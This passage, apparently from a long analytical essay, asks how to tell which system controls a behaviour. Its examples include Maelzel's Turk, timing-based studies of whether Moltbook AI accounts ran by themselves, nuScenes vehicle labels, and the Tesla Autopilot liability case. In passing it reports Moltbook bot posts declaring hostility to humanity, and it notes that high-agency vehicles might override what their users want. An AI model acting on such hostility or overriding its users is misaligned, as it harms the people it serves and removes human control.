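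One of Poe's observations involved an intervention. The opponent sat at a separate table, and Maelzel copied the moves between the two boards. Poe noticed that something stirred beneath the Turk's left shoulder about two seconds before the arm moved. If the opponent took back his move in those two seconds, the arm stayed still, although Maelzel had his back turned and had not yet changed the Turk's board. Poe concluded that the movements depended on somebody other than Maelzel who could see the opponent's board. He goes slightly too far in inferring a person, because a sensor could have passed the information to a machine, but he is right to rule out Maelzel if the observation is accurate. However, the observation fits badly with Mitchell's account, in which the operator learned the moves from discs under the Turk's own board and couldn't have known what happened at the other table. Either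 Poe was wrong about what he saw, or the operator had some source of information that Mitchell left out.

The best evidence came from outside the game. A man called Schlumberger travelled with Maelzel and apparently did nothing but help to pack and unpack. People often saw him just before and after a performance, but never during one. When he fell ill in Richmond, the performances stopped. Suppose Maelzel would have cancelled 1 performance in 20 for other reasons (an invented figure). The cancellation would then be about 20 times as likely if Schlumberger was essential as if he was not. The cancellation alone doesn't show that he was the player, because a show can also depend on the man who sets up the equipment. But a man who only did that would have no reason to disappear whenever the game began. Evans cites two people who knew Maelzel, the conjurer Antonio Blitz and Professor George Allen,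 as confirming that Schlumberger was the operator.

Poe was right that a person was hidden in the Turk but probably wrong about how he worked. He thought the operator sat up inside the Turk's body and watched the board through gauze in its chest. This would explain why the Turk had six candles on its board when its opponent had one, and why it played left-handed, since the man could reach across his own chest with his right hand to work machinery under its left shoulder. As Evans points out, this picture is incompatible with Mitchell's account. Poe also dismissed the idea that a magnet worked the Turk, because Maelzel let visitors leave a powerful one on the chest during play. That was a reasonable test of what moved the arm, but on Mitchell's account magnets gave the operator the information he needed to move it.

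### A body worked from far away

Anyone who took the chest apart would have found the Turk's operator. That would not have worked with Mephisto, a chess-playing figure first shown in London in 1878, because its operator sat in another room and played through mechanical and electrical connections. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a similar case, in which a remote Martian computer controls a human-like body.

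A system can behave just like an agent without being the source of that behaviour. Suppose the body walks to a taxi rank, asks for the airport and complains when the driver misses the exit. Anyone judging by behaviour alone would think it wanted to catch a flight, because a person who wanted to would act the same way, but nothing in the body works out what to do.

One reply is that the observer was right that an agent was at work but drew the system's boundary in the wrong place. If the computer has a goal and corrects the body's movements to reach it, the body is an object the computer controls, like the car. An experimenter could correct the mistake by jamming the signal, which would stop the body but not the computer. This reply succeeds only if the computer is itself an agent. If it merely looks up each movement in a list, we have to ask the same question about the list.

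### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each answer in a stored table, which contains a sensible reply for every point a conversation could reach. If a questioner could choose from just 1,000 remarks at each turn, the table would need about 10^30 entries to cover a ten-turn conversation. The example concerns what is possible in principle, and it shows that sensible answers don't prove that a machine is working anything out when it gives them.

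The people who wrote the table are the obvious candidates for the missing agent, since they understood the questions and chose the answers. The table and the process that produced it could together count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, as a thermostat and its design process do.

But Frankfurt's coasting driver was in control because she was ready to correct the car's course, and nobody is ready to correct Block's machine. Its writers might have died years before the conversation. They are more like someone who throws a ball than someone who drives a car, except that they prepared a response to anything the other speaker might say. Defenders of the reply can still attribute the conversation to an agent who acted in the past, but they have to give up the claim that anyone is guiding it now.

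If the table of answers came about by chance, sensible answers don't show that there is an agent anywhere. Suppose 1 random answer in 100 makes sense. The chance of ten sensible answers in a row is then (1/100)^10, or 1 in 10^20. Ten sensible answers are therefore overwhelming evidence of an agent somewhere, though they don't strictly prove that there is one.

Asking cleverer questions won't expose the table, because it has an entry for anything a person might say. If a questioner announces that "yes" will mean "no" from now on, much as the mechanic in the last test reversed a car's steering to see who adapted, the table has an entry for that announcement, followed by answers that fit the new rule.

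### Hidden operators in the laboratory

Researchers who study how people respond to robots often use hidden operators. Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2016), in *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*, say this is especially common in work with children, because speech recognition works less well with them. They proposed an experiment in which children would learn about the operator either before or after meeting the robot. It would test whether knowing affected how much the children trusted the robot and learned from it.

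The method's popularity doesn't show how often people are fooled, since a child may suspect something and not mention it. To measure that, researchers could run half the sessions with a person at the controls and half with software, then ask participants which they had met. Someone who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time, so only a higher score would show that behaviour had revealed the operator.

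### Regular and irregular posts on Moltbook

A much larger case of uncertain control arose in January 2026, when Moltbook opened as a social network for AI programs. Many of the programs used OpenClaw, a free framework with a scheduler called a *heartbeat*, which wakes a program at set intervals to check the site and perhaps post. Owners could also tell their programs what to post at any time. Newspapers around the world reported on posts that claimed the programs were conscious, announced a new religion about crustaceans or declared hostility to humanity.

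*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate the programs that ran by themselves from those that people were directing. Li measured how unevenly each account's posts were spaced using the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. It is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours and rises as the gaps become more uneven. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

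Li had no accounts with known operators on which to test the method, so its accuracy is unknown. The accuracy expected by chance is also unknown, because it depends on the true proportion of autonomous accounts. If 80 per cent of the accounts ran by themselves, a rule that called every account autonomous would be 80 per cent accurate but would never detect a person.

Two other studies of Moltbook reported very different figures. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two methods to the same 10,659 pairs of programs and humans. The first looked for several signs in the timing of posts, and the second used the coefficient of variation. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a rough estimate for the site's active posters over almost the same period as Li's study.

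| Source | Evidence used | Share with signs of human control or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Irregular gaps between posts | 54.8% |
| *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, first method | At least three of four timing signs | 8.8% |
| *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, second method | Irregular gaps between posts | 20.1% |
| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | Posting patterns and statements in profiles | 15–20% |

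The samples differ, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the second and third rows describe the same accounts, so the choice of method alone more than doubled the figure.

Li infers from irregular timing that a person is involved, as Poe did with the Turk, but a program's timing can also be irregular. A program can wake on schedule and skip a post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, regardless of what it did before, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts is √(1 - *p*). A program that posts half the time scores about 0.71, and one has to post more than three-quarters of the time to score below 0.5. Skipping posts this way can't raise the score above 1.0, but an interruption can. If a program leaves nineteen gaps of 4 hours and, because of a fault, one of 48, it scores more than 1.5 and would be classified as human-influenced.

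*Autoreflection* (2026) lists several such interruptions in a reply to Li. A program may respond to a mention, retry after the site refuses a request, or stop because its owner has shut a laptop. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own programs every 20 minutes for a week. They restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. This changed the timing of some sessions, but the programs followed the same written instructions in all of them.

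*Autoreflection* accepts that regular timing can show that an account is automated, since a person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. That seems right about how the posts are sent, but the timing doesn't show who wrote them, because a person can write a week's posts on Sunday and let a program send them. Li acknowledges that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by prompting a program at regular intervals.

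Even a program that nobody interrupts may be following its owner's wishes closely. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set out a program's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Some owners probably leave a lot open, while others specify almost everything. If an owner writes "promote this cryptocurrency every four hours", the program is pursuing her goal even though she isn't directing it from moment to moment. Her program doesn't fit well into a classification of accounts as either autonomous or human-influenced.

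### Speed and shared timing

Speed is a better sign of automation than regularity. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 most active accounts that were still in use at the end of a 40-day period. Ninety-nine of them had irregular timing, so Poe's rule would have made them people. But the typical gap between actions was under four minutes for these accounts, and often under one minute. The busiest of them acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No one can type that fast. The programs seem to have worked in rapid bursts with long pauses between them, which makes the gaps very uneven. (Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, whereas Li measured only posts, so the two results don't contradict each other directly.)

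Such speed rules out a person who types each comment, but not a person who starts each burst. Slowness doesn't rule out a program, because a programmer can add a delay. But a delay can sometimes reveal how far away the controller is. If Peacocke's computer were on Mars, a radio signal would take at least three minutes each way, so the body couldn't jump out of a cyclist's way until at least six minutes after the cyclist appeared. The body's makers could hide the delay by giving it some reflexes of its own, but then the computer would no longer control all its movements.

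Timing can also suggest that several objects share a controller. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of a set of 405,707 comments. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Li takes this as evidence of a single operator, and a shared script would explain it. But the four accounts' comments were more varied than usual, which Li concedes might point to several operators. The timing is good evidence that the accounts were connected, but much weaker evidence of how many people ran them.

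### When the connection breaks

Just as Schlumberger's illness stopped the Turk, a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. When the site came back, every program needed new login details. Li treats this as a natural experiment. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that people had hurried back to log in, while scheduled programs had to wait until their owners noticed the problem.

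This is the main support for Li's method, and it has a serious flaw. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that regular accounts made up 47.9 per cent of those active in the first few days after the restart, up from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown. Li's explanation there is that scheduled programs resumed before the human operators did because the programs did not need reconfiguring. The two explanations contradict each other on which accounts came back first and on whether scheduled programs needed a person to restart them. Either result would have confirmed the theory, so the experiment can't do much to support it.

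Cutting a connection also shows only that the connection was necessary. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total after the restart, and Li infers that people had been prompting them. But posts about "my human" also fell sharply, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent, and Li attributes that fall to a break in the site's own suggestions to the programs. Since a fall can have either cause, it doesn't identify the source. Similarly, a car that drives itself might stop when it loses its connection because it has lost its map. Nor does continued movement rule out a remote operator, since a remotely operated car might carry on for a while after losing its signal if it has stored the last part of the route.

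### Looking inside

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that these difficulties are unavoidable as long as we judge by behaviour. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems that behave alike may work quite differently inside. They think we should examine how a system processes information, and they distinguish three classes:

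- A *Class I* system has no memory. It passes on its input, perhaps stronger or weaker, without changing it in kind.
- A *Class II* system can transform its input and remember earlier inputs, but its rule for doing so stays the same.
- A *Class III* system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done.

In symbols, a Class III system produces an output R at time *t* by applying a rule T to its input I, with some random error ε, and then uses a further rule G to update T:

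R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are. They illustrate the difference with simulations of a *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. Under a repeating voltage, an ordinary memristor settles into a repeating pattern of current, which puts it in Class II. When they add a mechanism that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity according to its recent activity, the pattern drifts. This puts the memristor in Class III, though few people would call it an agent.

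The condition would exclude Block's machine, whose table never changes, but only if someone looked inside. Kagan and colleagues' own tests compare a system's inputs with its outputs, and a large enough table could list the outputs that an adaptive component would give. The tests use controlled inputs and are more precise than watching a chess game, but they still measure behaviour.

It is also unclear what counts as changing a rule. If G stays the same, we can treat T as part of the system's memory and describe the whole system as following one fixed rule, which would make it Class II. Kagan and colleagues themselves call T a "state variable" in a Class III system. Even their simplest example is unclear, since they put on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

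None of this would reveal a hidden operator unless the investigator already knew where to look. The Turk's pantograph is Class I, because it only copies the operator's hand. The chest with Schlumberger inside would pass as Class III, because he could learn from one game to the next. So would Peacocke's body, if the investigator tested it with the computer connected. Kagan and colleagues accept that the line between a system and its environment can be hard to draw, especially when one system operates inside another. They reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because it would make agency a matter of perspective. But an investigator has to draw the line between system and environment before using their classification.

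Looking inside a machine can also mislead when someone else decides what the observer sees. Maelzel's audiences looked into every compartment of the chest and became more convinced that nobody was inside. Poe noticed that Maelzel sometimes varied the order in which he opened the doors, but always closed the back of the adjacent cupboard before opening the main compartment, which would have been unnecessary if the chest had been full of machinery.

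## What depends on which system is called the agent?

Maelzel's audiences lost at most a game of chess by misjudging who was playing, but a mistake about who or what controls a vehicle can get somebody killed. However, predicting a car's next move requires knowing less about its controller than deciding who should pay for a crash.

### Parked cars and waiting cars

nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore, gives different labels to a car waiting at a red light and a car left at the kerb overnight, though both are standing still. It labels the first *stopped* because it has a driver who means to move, and the second *parked* because it has no such driver. It also labels bicycles and motorcycles by whether anyone is riding them.

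Two Renault Zoes recorded the collection's 1,000 scenes with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators then labelled two frames from each second. They drew a box round every object, gave it one of 23 classes, such as car or adult pedestrian, and followed it from frame to frame. They also gave it *attributes*, which Supervisely, a company that makes annotation software, describes as properties that can change while the class stays the same. When a driver leaves a stopped car, its class is still car, but its attribute changes from stopped to parked. The labels therefore treat having a controller as a temporary condition of a car rather than part of what makes it a car.

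The annotators could not ask drivers what they meant to do, but they could look ahead in the recordings. If a car drove off ten seconds later, it had probably been waiting. A forecasting system in traffic has to judge whether a car is waiting before the car moves.

If we forecast from speed alone, we would expect both cars to stay where they are. If the waiting car then pulls away at 2 metres per second squared (an invented but ordinary figure), it travels ½ × 2 × 3², or 9 metres, in three seconds. That is about two car lengths, far enough to hit somebody passing in front of it.

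Waiting vehicles are also easy to overlook because most stationary vehicles are parked. *NuScenes Dataset*, a summary sheet for the collection, lists 420,226 parked labels, 65,975 stopped and 149,203 moving. (A vehicle gets a new label in every frame, so the same vehicle can be counted many times.) Only 14 per cent of the labels for stationary vehicles are "stopped". The figures in *CAR* (2021) give almost the same share for nuImages, a companion collection of photographs. A system that labelled every stationary vehicle in nuScenes as parked would be right 86 per cent of the time but would miss every waiting vehicle.

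Other evidence can correct for this. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of waiting vehicles have their brake lights on, compared with 2 per cent of parked ones. If a stationary vehicle's brake lights are on, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is waiting from 14 per cent to

0.136 × 0.8 / (0.136 × 0.8 + 0.864 × 0.02) = 0.86

or 86 per cent. If the lights are off, the probability falls to about 3 per cent.

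Measuring speed more accurately doesn't seem to be enough. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection, compares a detection system using lidar with one using single camera images. The lidar system's estimates of car speeds were off by an average of 0.24 metres per second, against 1.78 for the camera system. Yet the lidar system gave cars the wrong attribute 36 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the camera system. The two systems detected motorcycles about equally well, but the lidar system gave them the wrong attribute 64 per cent of the time and the camera system 2 per cent. The systems differed in more than their sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensors' effect. But a camera would plausibly be better at showing whether someone is on a motorcycle.

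Wang's (2024) master's thesis, *Stationary Vehicle Classification Based on Scene Understanding*, explains how driving software benefits from telling parked, waiting and moving cars apart. Software that mistakes a waiting car for a parked one, or the reverse, may overtake when it shouldn't, hold up traffic or cause a collision. It also has to tell waiting cars from moving ones at a junction, because a driver who has stopped to wait expects others to go past, while a driver already turning left may expect them to give way.

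Wang's own system combines the vehicle's recent movements, the whole camera image, a close-up of the vehicle and a detailed map. It chose correctly between parked, stopped and moving 97.63 per cent of the time on Wang's test data. (Wang collected new data on the grounds that the existing large collections had no label for stopped vehicles, which overlooks nuScenes.)

Wang based the design on questions that human drivers implicitly ask about a nearby car, such as whether there is a driver inside. That helps predict what most cars will do, but it is misleading for a driverless taxi at a red light, which has an empty driver's seat and is about to move. Its brake lights and its recent arrival at the light are better evidence. The prediction depends on whether anything is ready to move the car, and it makes little difference whether that is a person in the car, a person in an office or a computer.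 Forecasters can treat the car and its controller as one unit without deciding whether the pair is really an agent.

### Suing a ship

After a crash, the injured people want to know who has to pay. Knowing that something was in control isn't enough to answer this, because the one who has to pay may not be the one who was guiding the vehicle.

Ships are an old example. Under admiralty law, someone with a claim over a collision can often sue the ship itself. A court can then arrest the ship, which bars it from leaving. If the claim succeeds and nobody pays, the court can sell the ship and put the proceeds toward the claim. One practical advantage is that the court can hold the ship even if its owner is on the other side of the world.

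This doesn't require anyone to think that the ship has goals. In an ordinary collision case, the court looks at whether the people in charge navigated carelessly. The ship is an object they control, and it also serves as security for the debt.

The same arrangement would be much less useful for cars. A ship may be worth as much as the damage it does, but a car that badly injures someone is seldom worth more than a small part of what that person is owed. People hurt by cars therefore usually need to find a person, company or insurer with more money.

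### A driver reaching for his phone

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility for a crash that happened while software was steering and a person was supposed to be watching. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

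In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which left the larger share with McGee. Tesla owes about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a report by the American site Electrek.

The 33 per cent doesn't measure how much of the driving Autopilot did, and the verdict doesn't follow from an account of who was guiding the car. McGee was looking for his phone and, unlike Frankfurt's coasting driver, wasn't ready to correct the car's course, so on Frankfurt's account he probably wasn't guiding it just before the crash. That doesn't excuse him, because guiding the car was his job, and a person can be responsible for a movement precisely because he should have been controlling it and wasn't.

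Tesla's share of the blame doesn't depend on whether Autopilot is an agent either. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the victims' side argued on appeal that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. These complaints are about what a company designed and what it told its customers, and they would make equal sense if the faulty part were a brake.

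Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the collision. In November 2026 it was still asking the federal appeals court to set the verdict aside, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. They told the court in July that such large punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If the verdict stands, they argued, the court should at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. On the figures above, this would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million, and the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

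Sometimes investigators do need to know which controller was acting at a given moment. In another fatal crash, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A bystander could have seen the car speed up, but not whether the driver or the software was accelerating it. The finding makes it harder to blame the software for the acceleration, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the driver meant to press the pedal or whether a better design would have prevented the crash.

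The division is more complicated when the person works remotely from an office. Suppose a driverless taxi stops at some roadworks and asks a remote worker which way to go. She chooses a side street, and the taxi hits a cyclist there. If the street was closed to cars, her choice seems to have contributed to the collision. If the taxi failed to brake, she may have had no chance to prevent it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that driverless vehicles must be able to make split-second decisions without consulting a human controller. The remote worker would be much more like a driver if she had been steering with a joystick. An investigator therefore needs to know what each person or system was controlling when things went wrong, not just that the car had a remote operator.

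### A definition that counts the self-driving car

So far, "agent" has meant a system whose behaviour is guided towards goals. This definition does not specify how much a system must be able to do to count as guiding its own behaviour. Two recent proposals set very different thresholds.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, define *functional agency* by three conditions:

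- The system can generate actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
- It can represent how its actions are related to outcomes.
- It can adapt when that relationship changes, so that it keeps or improves its performance.

Functional agency is based on Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of agents. A system can have it even when someone else sets the objective. For example, a car whose passenger chooses the airport can still have functional agency if it works out how to get there.

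Miehling and colleagues treat functional agency as a matter of degree. In their comparison, a self-driving car steers and brakes according to its estimate of its state and surroundings, has a model of how these actions change its position and speed, and adjusts to conditions. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but they exclude it because it has no model of outcomes and always responds in the same way. People rank highest because they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently, and can change how they learn.

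Adaptation is the condition most likely to cause disagreement. A car needs more distance to stop on a wet road, so one that brakes earlier in the rain is adjusting to a change in what its actions do. But it may only be following a fixed rule its programmers wrote for wet roads, in which case it is responding to one more input, as a slightly better thermostat might. A self-driving car that could not adapt to reversed steering would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, but Miehling and colleagues count self-driving cars as having some functional agency. Miehling and colleagues' definition is probably broader in practice than the one they started from.

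### A definition that separates agency from autonomy

In *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) caution against assuming that a car is more of an agent because it drives itself. They define *autonomy* as the capacity to operate by internal rules or learned policies without external control, and *agency* as the capacity to interpret or form goals, weigh alternatives, deal with people and other machines, adapt, and call on outside help. They treat these as separate dimensions, so a vehicle can have a lot of one and little of the other.

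They suggest five levels of vehicle agency, as an illustration:

| Level | What the vehicle can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follow fixed rules | Basic cruise control |
| 1 | Adapt to traffic or weather | Choosing a new route round a jam |
| 2 | Interpret a general request | "Take me to a quiet place" |
| 3 | Discuss and revise a plan | Explaining a detour and offering alternatives |
| 4 | Form its own goals within limits | Arranging its own repairs |

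This scale doesn't require the vehicle to steer itself. A person could do all the driving while software in the dashboard inferred what she wanted and suggested where to go. Yu and colleagues would describe this car as having high agency and low autonomy.

They also suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that agency might explain why people learn to drive with tens of hours of practice while self-driving systems need millions of miles of data. But a learner driver has already spent years walking, watching traffic and riding in cars, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison also doesn't show that giving a car the abilities on their scale would make it learn faster.

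The scale gives a lot of weight to conversation. This makes sense for a car meant to serve passengers, but it is an odd test of agency in general, since Frankfurt's spider guides its own legs and can't converse.

### Three cars, two answers

Applying both definitions to the vehicle alone, without any person who is driving it, gives these results:

| Vehicle | Functional agency | Agency on Yu's scale | Autonomy |
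|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver and no driving aids | No | Level 0 | Low |
| The same car with an assistant that understands general requests | Not in its driving | Level 2 | Low |
| Car that a distant person steers throughout | No | Level 0 | Low |
| Self-driving taxi that accepts only an address | Yes | Level 1 | High |
| Self-driving taxi that can discuss the journey | Yes | Level 3 | High |

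The answers are the same for the plain driven car and the remotely steered car because neither vehicle chooses its own movements. If the boundary includes the person, the combined system easily meets the conditions for functional agency, but only because the person does. Yu and colleagues compare a vehicle with limited control over its movements to a person who acts through an interface that follows their gaze. The remote operator also acts through an interface. Her ability to understand a passenger's request is no more reason to raise the car's own level than it would be if she were in the driver's seat.

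The definitions disagree most about the car with the talking assistant and the taxi that accepts only an address. Yu and colleagues' scale ranks the first car higher, even though a person has to do all the driving. Functional agency favours the taxi, which can get round a closed street by itself. (The assistant may have some functional agency of its own, since Miehling and colleagues grant a limited degree to language models, but it isn't using it to drive.)

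Functional agency is the more useful idea for predicting what the vehicle will do if conditions change. A pedestrian can expect the taxi to correct for a slippery road or an obstacle without help, whereas the driven car depends on its driver. Functional agency is also closer to what a safety analyst needs, because overlooking the part that adapts can mean overlooking a dangerous incentive, as with the actor and the critic.

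Yu and colleagues' scale is useful for designing a transport service or deciding what to ask of it. In one of their examples, a passenger has a heart attack in a self-driving car. A car with low agency might drive perfectly and still take the passenger to the office. One with high agency would detect that the passenger was not responding, identify the problem and get help. But a car that can revise its passenger's goals can also revise them wrongly, and Yu and colleagues mention false alarms and cars that override what their users want.

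Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, with no single threshold. The capacities are representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing these things without outside control. They see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent of a kind, as long as we remember how limited it is. They treat autonomy as one dimension of agency, whereas Yu and colleagues treat it as a separate property. A self-driving taxi would score well on planning its route but would still get its destination from the passenger.

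A profile gives more information than a yes or no, but someone still has to decide which capacities matter. It also describes only what a system can do, not what it is doing. For example, Fong and colleagues say that a fully autonomous vehicle collected the nuScenes data, but also that expert drivers drove the cars. Both can be true if the cars were able to drive themselves and people did the driving. This is Wong's distinction between whether a system can act and whether a particular movement is its action. If one of the cars had hit somebody, its ability to drive itself would not have shown that it was driving, and an investigator would still have had to find out what the person at the wheel was doing.
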